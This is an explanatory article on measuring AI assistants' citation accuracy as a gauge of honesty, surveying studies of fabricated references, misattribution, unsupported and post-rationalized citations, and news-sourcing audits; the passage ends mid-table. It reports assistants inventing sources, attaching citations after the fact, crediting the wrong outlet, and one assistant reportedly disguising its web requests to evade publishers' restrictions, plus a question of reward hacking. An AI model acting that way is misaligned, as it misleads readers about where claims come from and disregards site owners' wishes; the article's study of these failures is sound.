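# Source attribution accuracy as a measure of honesty in language models

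## What a citation tells the reader and how assistants produce one

A citation is a link, reference or named source that a writer offers as support for a particular claim. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now routinely provide them. The language models behind these assistants produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, and some of that text is fluent but false. Citations give readers a way to check it, but the cited source may not exist, may be the wrong one, or may not support the claim. Researchers and newsrooms have started to count these failures, which raises the question of whether an assistant's rate of false citations can measure its honesty (whether it states what it represents as true) or only its accuracy (whether what it states is true).

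### Four routes to a printed source

The oldest way for an assistant to produce a citation is from recall. A model without a search tool works only from its parameters, the numerical weights set by training on large text collections, and cannot look up the documents it was trained on. When a user asks for a reference, the model composes the author, title and web address as it composes everything else, as a likely continuation of the text so far. The result is usually right for a famous book, but for an obscure article it may be a reference to a work that does not exist. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) note in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that models without retrieval, especially early versions of ChatGPT, commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

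*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, as coupling a retriever, which finds relevant documents, with a generator, usually a language model, which drafts the answer from them. In a typical system, the retriever turns the user's question into a search and returns a handful of passages. The software adds these passages to the model's input, each labeled with a number or an address, and the model inserts the labels as it writes its answer. This makes it harder for the model to invent a source outright, since it mostly picks from labels that belong to real documents. But the model doesn't have to use the passages. It can answer from what training stored in its parameters and then add the label of a passage that looks suitable.

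Other systems deliberately add citations after the answer is written. In the simplest version, the model writes an answer without any sources, and a second step searches for documents that match each statement. Wallat and colleagues also describe a version in which the model reads retrieved documents, writes an answer without citations, and a separate search then adds them. Because the two searches are independent, the answer may be based on one document while the link points to another. These links look the same on the page as links the model inserted while writing.

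A deep research agent searches, reads, searches again based on what it found, and eventually writes a long report with citations throughout. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran such agents on 14 different models, with standing instructions that fixed the citation format and a minimum depth of search. In one experiment they varied the cap on tool calls (requests to an outside program, such as a search engine) from 2 to 150. At the upper end, the model has to write from a large number of pages, and Onweller and colleagues suspect that it then mixes up facts from different pages. Some developers no longer leave all the tracking of sources to the model. Anthropic's Citations API, a service for programmers, returns references that point to exact character positions in the source document. This should show where a cited passage is, but not whether it supports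 the claim.

### Five assertions in one link

Suppose a user asks whether guarded parking reduces bicycle theft, and an assistant replies with this sentence:

> Bicycle thefts in Harnwick fell by 31 percent in 2025 after the city opened guarded parking at the station, a result that police chief Ana Roth called "better than we had planned for."

The example ends with a link to an article in the *Harnwick Courier* of March 12, 2026. The town, the chief and the newspaper are invented. If the citation is sound, the *Courier* published the article, its reporter obtained the figure and interviewed Roth, and the assistant wrote its sentence from that article. An ordinary reader who sees the link will assume all of this without thinking. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the others are true, or at least without changing how the page looks.

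| What the reader assumes | How the example breaks | Name of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | The address looks like one of the *Courier*'s, but the newspaper never published such an article | Fabricated source |
| It is the right source | The link opens the *Harnwick Post*, which copied the story a day later, and the assistant credits the *Post* with the figure and the interview | Misattribution |
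| It supports the claim | The link opens the *Courier*'s article, where the 31 percent fall is for the station alone; thefts across the city fell by 4 percent | Unsupported citation |
| The quoted words are exact | The article has the right figure, but Roth's words in it are "a little better than planned" | Misquotation |
| The answer drew on it | The article matches the sentence in every detail, but the assistant wrote from a police press release and attached the *Courier*'s link afterwards | Unfaithful citation |

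Some of these breaks are easier to misidentify than the table suggests. A dead link is weak evidence of a fabricated source, because publishers move and delete pages. Onweller and colleagues' automatic link check gives the same failing score to a missing page, a timeout and a site that blocks access. Misattribution, by contrast, can pass a check. The *Post*'s page contains both the figure and the quotation in the sentence, so only someone who traces the story back will notice that another newspaper did the reporting.

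Checking whether a source supports a claim requires close reading. Onweller and colleagues test separately whether a page covers the same topic as the claim and whether it supports the specific facts, numbers and dates. The article about the station would easily pass the first test but fail the second, and a hurried reader might stop checking after spotting "31 percent" on the page.

It is also not always clear how much text a link covers. If the Harnwick answer had three sentences and one link at the end, the link could be meant to support all three or only the last. The software that Onweller and colleagues wrote to extract citations applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, and most readers probably do the same. An assistant can therefore attribute more to a source than it contains by where it places the link. An assistant can also leave the most important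 claim uncited. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer to a question about how long a character called Gabby is in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer had five source numbers on the words "novel" and "the choice" and none on "three months," the one fact the user had asked for. Even if every link were sound, the reader would have no source to check that fact against. Researchers therefore measure the coverage of claims (citation recall) separately from the soundness of individual links (citation precision).

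The assumption that the answer drew on its source is the most open to dispute of the five. Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. To illustrate the last condition, they use the question of Germany's capital, with one retrieved document stating that the capital is Berlin and another praising Berlin's night-life. The citation is faithful if the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it. But a model that already had "Berlin" from training and then found a passage that agreed would give the same answer and link, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Readers can see this only when the model matches poorly and cites the night-life document because it contains the word "Berlin".

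Human authors often write down something they know and find a reference for it later, and nobody calls the footnote false if the book supports the claim. That seems a fair defense when an assistant does the same for the capital of Germany. It is weaker in the Harnwick example, where the reader assumes a newspaper established the figure, but the assistant had only the word of the police about their own results. Wallat and colleagues raise this problem for law and medicine, where documents are complex enough that comparing the claim with the source may not settle whether the claim is right. The reader then relies on the process that produced the answer, and the link is misleading about that process. The assumption that the answer came from the cited source therefore appears to matter roughly in proportion to how much the reader uses the source to judge the answer.

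### Whether readers open the links

A reader who follows the link can discover a fabricated source, a misquotation or an unsupported claim, often within a minute. It is uncertain how many readers follow the link, and the published figures are easy to misread.

Many people now get information from AI. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) summarizes the *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, a nine-country survey by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. In the survey, 38% of respondents had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, and 57% had seen or engaged with an AI-generated answer or summary on a search page. Asked why they use AI, 64% chose faster and easier answers, and only 21% said the information is more reliable than what they get elsewhere. People who use AI to save effort may be unlikely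 to check its sources. Yet 75% of those who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers.

The best recent data on how often readers click through to sources concern news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source, ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. The comparable figures are 44% for search engines and 36% for social media, although the three groups of users differ considerably.

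A much smaller number from the same survey has been repeated more widely. In *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the Reuters Institute reports that 4% always or often click through from AI, against 19% from search and 17% from social media. That 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, including the great majority who never use a chatbot for news. Only 9% do, and 4 out of 9 is roughly the 42% above. The technology site The Decoder included the number in the key points of *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, writing that 44% of active users trust AI news while "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources." Most readers will take that to mean 4% of active users. The source is real and contains the number, but it doesn't support that reading, so this is a published case of the Harnwick station error.

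The true figure is probably even lower than 42%. The Reuters Institute warns that people misremember their behavior and tend to give answers that make them look good. People who use chatbots for news are also unusually interested in news, so someone asking about a recipe or a rash may well click less often.

Readers don't always click a source to check the story. Across the 27 markets, 51% of chatbot users who click do so for more detail. That share is lower than among users of search or social media, and chatbot users are more likely than those users to click to verify the story or learn about its source. The University of Navarra's *Chatbots are reducing the tendency to click on news sources* reports that 38% of Spanish chatbot news users click always or often, 42% click sometimes and 15% do not click. In Spain, however, those who click are less likely to do so to verify the story, at 27%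 compared with 32% for search and social media. If that 27% covers everyone who clicks at all, about one in five Spanish chatbot news users ever clicks to verify a story.

Publishers' own research gives lower figures. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers (AOP). In the association's report on the survey, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) says that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI summary on top. The study should be read with some caution, because the AOP's members lose money when readers stay inside the assistant, and low click figures strengthen their case against the AI companies. Google has an interest too, and its news program helps fund the *Digital News Report*, as the Oxford student newspaper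 Cherwell (2026) reported. *1% click-through rate*, an article in the marketing publication Campaign Asia, credits the Pew Research Center for the far lower figure in its title, which concerns Google's AI summaries. A click-through rate counts occasions while the surveys count people, so the figures can differ widely without contradicting each other. Simon told the BBC, in *Publishers fear AI summaries are hitting online traffic*, that the full effect of these summaries is hard to know without independent access to the click data that Google and the publishers hold.

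On any of these figures, a large share of readers do not regularly open the source. That makes the five assumptions more important, since these readers can judge a citation only by how it looks. The AOP survey suggests that appearance strongly affects trust. Reeves reports in *AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (2026) that more than 90% of respondents trusted an AI answer when it cited a media brand they trusted completely. The figure was around 25% for a brand they neither trusted nor distrusted, and around 10% for one they completely distrusted. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and it is the result publishers would hope for. Still, it fits with ordinary experience, and it means that a false citation to a respected newspaper can mislead readers who never open it.

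### From counting failures to judging honesty

Outsiders can count most of these failures, which makes them practical for measuring honesty. Checking whether a page exists or a quotation matches requires no access to the model's internals. Some researchers already describe the problem in moral terms. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked whether rewarding search agents for correct answers also teaches them "to cite honestly," and measured the share of unfaithful citations.

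The same broken link can be produced in very different ways, but each case counts as one fabricated source. A model without a search tool that cites the nonexistent *Courier* article may have had no way to tell it from a real one. An agent that had the police press release open but cited the *Courier*'s address because a newspaper looks better would have known where its sentence came from.

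## Sources that do not exist

If the *Courier* link in the Harnwick example leads to an error message, the assistant may have fabricated the source. But the newspaper may instead have moved or deleted a real article, or its website may block automated visitors and people without a subscription from seeing the page. The reader can't tell which of the three has happened.

### Two checks on one address

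In April 2026, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch tried to separate these cases on a large scale in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Their software first requests each cited address, and the server replies with a code: 200 means the page loaded, 404 means no page has that address, and 403 means the visitor is not allowed to see it. They counted an address as non-resolving if the server returned any error code except 403, or did not reply. Academic publishers often send 403 to automated visitors for pages that people can open.

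The second check looks up non-resolving addresses in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a copy from any date, the page once existed, and Rao and colleagues call the link stale. Otherwise, they call it "hallucinated," meaning fabricated.

Rao and colleagues ran the checks on two collections. DRBench has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, with answers that other researchers had gathered from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analyzed ten of these systems. They report 53,090 addresses in the collection, but their counts for the ten systems add up to only 23,269, so the larger number presumably includes systems they left out. For ExpertQA, they asked three models 2,177 questions from 32 fields and checked 168,021 addresses. The ranges most often quoted from the paper, 3 to 13% fabricated and 5 to 18% non-resolving, come from the ten DRBench systems.

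| System | Type | Addresses | Fabricated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Single search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Single search | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | Agent | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Single search | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | Single search | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% |
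| GPT-4.1 mini | Single search | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Single search | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Single search | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | Agent | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The thirteen excluded systems include three whose cited addresses were all classified as fabricated. Rao and colleagues took this as a sign that those systems had done no real search. That could be a reason to include them, since the study was meant to find systems that cite pages without searching. But the first check had also returned no usable result for these three, so the 100% may be a fault in the data.

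Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7% of the addresses they cited, against 4.8% for the eight systems that search once. Rao and colleagues suspect that an agent blends the address patterns of many pages into plausible new ones. However, Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses and accounts for the whole gap, while OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight simpler systems. With only two agents and such different results, the comparison mostly reflects one Google product from 2025. That product cited an average of 113 addresses per question, so a typical report would have contained about 15 fabricated links.

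The last column shows that the four GPT-4 models produced no stale links. Any search index contains some pages that have since disappeared, so a system that cites its search results should produce some. Rao and colleagues therefore infer that these models' broken links did not come from search. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on only about 110 broken links. Another possible explanation is that the software added a tracking code to the end of each address, which could have made the archive miss pages it holds under the plain address.

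In the ExpertQA results, 5.4% of addresses in business did not resolve, compared with 11.4% in theology. The spread between fields was widest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. In medicine the figure was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't measure how often models invent addresses. They include stale links, and Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the search tools' own records, including the results that Anthropic's tool had returned to the model, so the models did not compose them. The differences between fields probably have more to do with how fast pages disappear and how current each search index is.

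### Why the count can err in both directions

Rao and colleagues describe their fabrication rates as conservative lower bounds, and some of their reasons are sound. If a publisher returns 403 to every automated visitor, an invented address on its site is left out of the count. Some websites display a general page for any address, so an invented one can pass as live. The archive may also have saved an error page at an address that never had an article, which would make a fabricated link look stale.

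But the count can also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as fabricated. Rao and colleagues concede this in a footnote but keep the term "lower bound." They also reopened a sample of problem addresses in a full browser, and about half of the 65 that had earlier given a connection error belonged to working sites. The main count treats a connection error as non-resolving, so a working page that the archive had missed could also count as fabricated.

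A later study gives a rough idea of how large the over-count might be. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They used a slightly stricter test, calling a link fabricated only if the server reported the page as missing or gone and the Wayback Machine had no copy. They also separated cited addresses that came from a search from those the model supplied itself.

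Of the 159,580 cited addresses that ChatGPT's own search had returned, 3,190 (2.00%) met the test for fabrication, compared with 0.97% of the 8,930 that it had not returned. A model that copies an address from its search results has not made it up, so unless the search tool was returning bad addresses, most of those 3,190 links must be real pages that the archive never saved. The test therefore seems to wrongly flag about 2% of ordinary links. The rate may be lower for recent answers, because some of the conversations were old and their pages had more time to vanish.

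Compared with that, the 3.0 to 3.5% at the top of the table is weak evidence that those systems invented anything. The 13.3% for Google's agent is much too high to explain this way. Amani and colleagues also tested newer models through their developers' APIs, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, all released between February and May 2026. They put fabricated links at 1 to 2% there as well, about what the test would show if these models invented almost no addresses.

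### Letting models check their own links

Rao and colleagues turned their method into urlhealth, a small open-source program that labels a web address as live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. They gave it to three models as a tool for answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions, and let the models check their links and revise their answers over several rounds. The share of non-resolving links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

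The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is less certain. In the main ExpertQA run, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links and 9.4% of Claude's did not resolve. The repair run used urlhealth's rules and a fifth of the questions, and its starting figures were 16.0% for GPT-5.1 and 4.9% for Claude, so the models' order had reversed before any repair began. GPT-5.1 also had 46 links per question in the main run but 11 in the repair run. If the first list contains everything the search tool consulted and the second only what the model proposed to cite, part of the improvement comes from counting different things. Rao and colleagues also report that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links were likely fabricated, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 0.6% unless the 1.8% includes links that the model proposed and later dropped.

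A weaker model gained much less from the tool. In a preliminary run with gpt-5-nano, 7.5% of the links in the final answers were still not live. The model called urlhealth and received the warnings, but then proposed the flagged addresses again. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 48 fabricated links remained. To benefit from such a tool, developers therefore probably need software that removes flagged links, at least for small models.

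The tool also left many addresses undetermined: 10.3% for Gemini and about 20% for the other two. Rao and colleagues opened 600 of these in a full browser and concluded that 89% were not dead: 32% displayed the page, and 57% led to a paywall or a block on a working site. A paywall or block shows that the publisher exists but not that the article does, since an invented article at the same publisher could produce the same screen. This matters most for academic sources, because scholarly publishers use such blocks heavily.

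### References without a link

Many references give only an author, a title and a journal, with no web address to test. A checker has to search catalogs for a matching work, and a failed search may mean the work is obscure or the reference contains a mistake.

In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models without web search. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it in full. They searched for every title in four large indexes of scholarly work. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that was in none of the indexes. The rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B, and was 35.3% among the five models released in 2026.

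The task was unusually hard. In 50 of the 69 passages, the removed reference was one that Topaz and colleagues had earlier identified as fabricated, so a real paper that fits the gap may not exist. If none exists, the right response is to decline, but only two of the 26 models did so with any frequency. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information, which is why its overall fabrication rate is the lowest. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of its references, more than the 13.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered. A fabrication rate is close to useless as a measure of honesty without the abstention rate. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) addresses the separate question of whether training rewards models for inventing references.

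References to real papers also contained errors. When the title and identifier were real, the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. When the list was wrong, the model typically had the first author right and invented the rest.

Tests on the latest models are scarce because research lags behind releases. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 published comparisons of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old at publication. One exception is *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), which retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released up to September 2026. One was Walters and Wilder's 2023 finding that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou class the finding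 as expired, which they define as having at most a fifth of the original effect remaining.

This conflicts less with Topaz and colleagues than it seems. A model writing a literature review can choose which works to cite and stay with famous ones, but it doesn't have that choice when it has to fill one particular gap in a specialist paper. The newest models probably invent fewer references in everyday use, but there is little evidence yet on how they handle a request for an obscure source.

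Checking references automatically is harder than producing them. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,475 real and 2,967 fake references in *CiteAudit* to test automatic checkers. They count a real paper cited with the wrong author or journal as fake, so some of these are errors about real sources and not fabricated sources in the sense used here. They made most of the fakes by altering real entries, and collected 467 from actual manuscripts.

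On the artificial set, GPT-5.2 caught 2,284 of 2,500 fake references and never flagged a real one. On references from actual manuscripts, it flagged 1,379 of 2,889 genuine ones as fake, and the commercial detector GPTZero wrongly flagged 1,358. Genuine references in manuscripts have abbreviations, missing fields and preprint dates, which apparently cause the checkers to misclassify them as fabricated.

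Shi and colleagues built their own system that searches the web and scholarly databases and then compares the details. It caught 444 of the 467 real-world fake references and wrongly flagged 149 genuine ones, about 5%. That is a large improvement, but it was measured on a set in which 14% of the references were fake. If only 1% of a journal's references were fake, about five of every six flagged references would be genuine at the same error rates. An editor could use such a system to choose which references to look up, but a flag alone would not be enough to accuse an author.

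### Invented references in print

Fabricated references now appear in published work in large numbers, although estimates of how many differ widely. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from preprint servers and the medical archive PubMed Central, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. Topaz led another audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, of about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central only. Its main result, as given in 林's (2026) Chinese-language interview with Topaz, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, was that invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

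Even if every paper in Topaz's audit had the 2026 rate, the total would be only about 14,000 invented references, a tenth of Yin's figure for one year. The preprint servers may explain some of the gap. The threshold for calling a reference invented probably explains more, since Topaz told 林 that avoiding false alarms was the hardest technical problem. Both audits still find a steep rise. Topaz became interested in the subject when an AI tool added an invented reference to one of his own commentaries. He missed it when he checked the references, and a journal editor caught it.

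*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the aging brain that the journal *PNAS* published in September 2025 and retracted on July 6, 2026. The commentary's authors had probably started from real sources. They had a list of PubMed identifiers, the numbers that the medical database assigns to papers, and used Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references. They did not check the output. Most of the dozen or more references in the published article do not appear in public databases. Ordinary software routinely looks up such numbers, but here a language model seems to have written plausible entries instead.

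Consultants and lawyers have had the same problem. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of*... (Hale, 2026) described many AI inventions in a publication by the accounting firm KPMG. Hale also relayed a warning from GPTZero about a rise in invented citations. GPTZero's detector often flagged genuine references in the CiteAudit test, so a person needs to look up each item it flags. In court, the opposing side and the judge have good reason to look up citations. Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, reported on June 30, 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had cited cases that do not exist. After they were caught, they filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

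## Real information credited to the wrong source

In the Harnwick example, the answer wrongly credited the *Post* with a figure and an interview that the paper had copied from the *Courier*. A milder failure is to name the *Courier* but link to the *Post*, which gives the right credit but sends the reader to a copy. Another is to name no newspaper, which makes no false claim about the source but leaves the reader unable to tell a reporter's finding from a police press release.

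The best-known figures on this problem come from two 2025 audits. One found that more than 60% of answers were wrong, and the other found a serious problem in 45% of answers. Both figures include many problems other than misattribution.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight search tools in February 2025 and published the results a month later in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers randomly chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers. They gave each tool an excerpt from every article and asked for the article's headline, original publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. The tools were ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and two versions of xAI's Grok.

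The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, because the researchers used only excerpts that brought up the original article in Google's first three results. It may be harder for a chatbot, because its software often rewrites the user's message before searching and can lose the excerpt's exact wording.

The researchers graded each answer by hand on whether it had the right article, publisher and URL. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more often than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more answers right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

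The total combines different kinds of failure. Out of 200 prompts for Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages, and Columbia Journalism Review notes that Grok often identified the right article but invented a URL for it. If the graders marked every answer with a broken link wrong, about four fifths of Grok 3's errors included one. The clearest count of misattribution is for DeepSeek, which credited the excerpt to the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

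Several publishers in the sample had contracts with the AI companies. Such contracts typically give a company direct access to the publisher's articles, but they did not reliably make attribution more accurate. *Time*, which has deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. The *San Francisco Chronicle* is covered by a deal between its owner and OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts and gave no URL for it.

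The researchers ran each query once, and the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day. They also used only ten articles per publisher, so the results for a single newspaper are weak evidence. But the gap between 37% and 94% is much too large to be due to chance.

### Grading answers to ordinary questions

Few people paste an excerpt into a chatbot and ask where it came from. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested something closer to normal use. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025.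 Those that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

In all, 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to the shared questions, plus 353 answers to questions that individual broadcasters had added. The published percentages come from the shared questions. The journalists rated each answer on five criteria, including sourcing, accuracy and context, as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant issue is one that materially affects the answer. At least one appeared in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common cause, with significant issues in 31% of answers.

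The appendix gives the counts behind these figures. The factual errors in the table leave out mistakes in quotations, which the journalists graded separately.

| Assistant | Answers | Serious sourcing problem | Lesser sourcing problem | Serious factual error | Any serious problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 675 | 72% | 13% | 14% | 76% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 24% | 35% | 20% | 36% |
| Copilot | 675 | 15% | 23% | 18% | 37% |
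| Perplexity | 681 | 15% | 29% | 16% | 30% |

Gemini accounts for 483 of the 848 answers with a serious sourcing problem, and excluding it lowers the overall rate from 31% to 18%. Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of serious factual errors, and when quotation errors are included, the rates for all four assistants are between 18% and 22%. An assistant can evidently be about as accurate as its competitors but far worse at showing where its information came from. Measuring attribution therefore reveals problems that measuring accuracy misses, which is necessary for it to be useful as a measure of honesty.

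The serious sourcing problems are again mixed, and include answers without a link to a specific page, links to pages that do not support the claim, and false or uncheckable statements about the source. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it credited an organization by name, with a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources," but linked to a different organization or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of its answers.

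That 54% is the study's closest figure to a rate of misattribution, although some of the credits that could not be checked may have been correct. In one answer for the American broadcaster NPR, Gemini introduced most of the text as "drawing from NPR sources" and listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly cited CBC News for statements about the role of climate change. None of its five links went to CBC, and CBC's journalists could find such statements only in interviews with experts.

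The wording of the prompts probably contributed to this. Each broadcaster began its questions by asking for its own material, for example with "Use NPR sources where possible." The EBU suspects that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without drawing on its articles. Most people do not begin their questions that way, so the 54% may well overstate how often Gemini credited the wrong organization in everyday use. The result is still troubling, because a user who asks for a particular source has particular reason to care whether the answer comes from it.

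The rate of serious sourcing problems also varied by broadcaster, from 14% to 51%, even though all asked the same questions. Language, the setup of each broadcaster's website and the strictness of its journalists could all have contributed, but the EBU did not design the study to separate their effects.

### Why the two headline figures do not compare

The two audits measured different things, so the drop from 60% in February 2025 to 45% in June 2025 is little evidence of improvement.

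In the Tow Center's test, the citation was the whole answer, so a tool that failed to find the article had nothing else to offer. An answer in the EBU study might contain a dozen claims and as many links, and one serious fault was enough to count the answer as faulty, so longer answers had more chances to fail. Copilot's answers were the shortest and had few links, which probably helped it on sourcing and may explain why it did worst on context. The audits also treated refusals differently. The Tow Center kept them in its total of 1,600 queries, which lowers the error rate of tools that often refuse. The EBU removed them, but the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

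The threshold for counting an error matters even more. The Tow Center didn't consider whether a mistake would mislead anyone, so it counted a wrong URL for the right article as an error. The 31% in the EBU study excludes sourcing problems that the journalists considered minor. When minor problems are included, 56% of answers had a sourcing problem and 81% had a problem of some kind.

The people who did the grading also had an interest in the result. *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), an article by the German broadcaster DW, which took part in the study, reports that the EBU is pressing governments and regulators to act and has joined a campaign for AI companies to take more responsibility for the news they use. The study also includes a request for regulators to consider how prominently assistants display public broadcasters' content. High error rates strengthen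 the case for all of these measures. The Tow Center, which belongs to a journalism school, also wrote with publishers' interests in mind, but its graders had less room for judgment because they could check whether a web address led to the article. The EBU study's graders had to decide whether a problem such as a vague credit to Swedish television was a significant issue.

DW reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, so prejudice against Google is unlikely to explain the gap between Gemini and the rest. A second team at each broadcaster reviewed every issue marked as significant, which would mostly have removed false alarms. The instructions also told graders not to penalize an assistant for using other publishers. The journalists could still have been strict with all four assistants, and the EBU does not report how often two of them would have agreed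 about the same answer. The comparison between assistants is therefore more reliable than the 31% or 45% figure itself.

Part of the ranking is the same in both audits. Perplexity had the lowest error rate in the first and tied for the lowest rate of serious sourcing problems in the second. Gemini did badly in both, and gave only one completely correct answer out of 200 in the Tow Center's test.

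### Newer systems

Both audits describe products from the first half of 2025. Their only direct evidence of change comes from the BBC, which had run a smaller version of its study in December 2024. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with serious sourcing problems fell to 10–15% for ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity but stayed at about 47% for Gemini. The comparison is rough because the BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants the first time and free versions the second. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to repeat the research on a rolling basis.

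Two audits from early 2026 address some of the same questions with newer models, although these are older than the models Queen and Zou retested. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over 14 days in February. Software wrote the questions, in six languages, from BBC articles published the same day, and the prompt asked the models to cite their sources. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in none. GPT-5 still chose the right answer 85.0% of the time and Claude 90.4%, so they must have found most of the facts elsewhere.

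These figures are not rates of misattribution, because Suzgun and colleagues accepted any source that had the right fact. If the BBC and a local newspaper both attended a press conference, a link to the local newspaper is sound. The BBC also forbids many AI companies to collect its pages and has threatened to sue over it, so a company that complies can hardly cite the BBC. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's higher rate may reflect looser compliance with such restrictions, and they mention a security firm's report that Grok disguised its requests to a website as those of ordinary browsers. If that is right, Grok credited the BBC most often partly because it ignored the BBC's wishes, and how often an assistant cites the original source would be a poor guide to its honesty.

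Relying on another source can also change the answer. A BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors. English-language sources put the share at 10 to 12%, and models that found those sources gave the higher figure. Suzgun and colleagues attribute about a third of all errors to this kind of substitution, in which a model's answer accurately reflects a source other than the article behind the question.

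The other audit, *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026), looks at answers that don't name their source. The two McGill University researchers asked cheaper models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. When the question only mentioned the topic, 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. The models named the outlet whose article the question was based on in 1 to 16% of cases. The many readers who don't click links would rarely learn whose reporting it was.

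The models named the outlet far more often when the question named it and asked for citations, with rates ranging from 74% for Grok to 97% for Claude. Bridgman and Owen conclude that good attribution is technically possible and that companies choose not to make it the default, but their own figures for links make this less certain.

| Model | Named the outlet when prompted | Linked to a Canadian news site by default | Linked when prompted |
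|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 97% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini | 95% | 69% | 69% |
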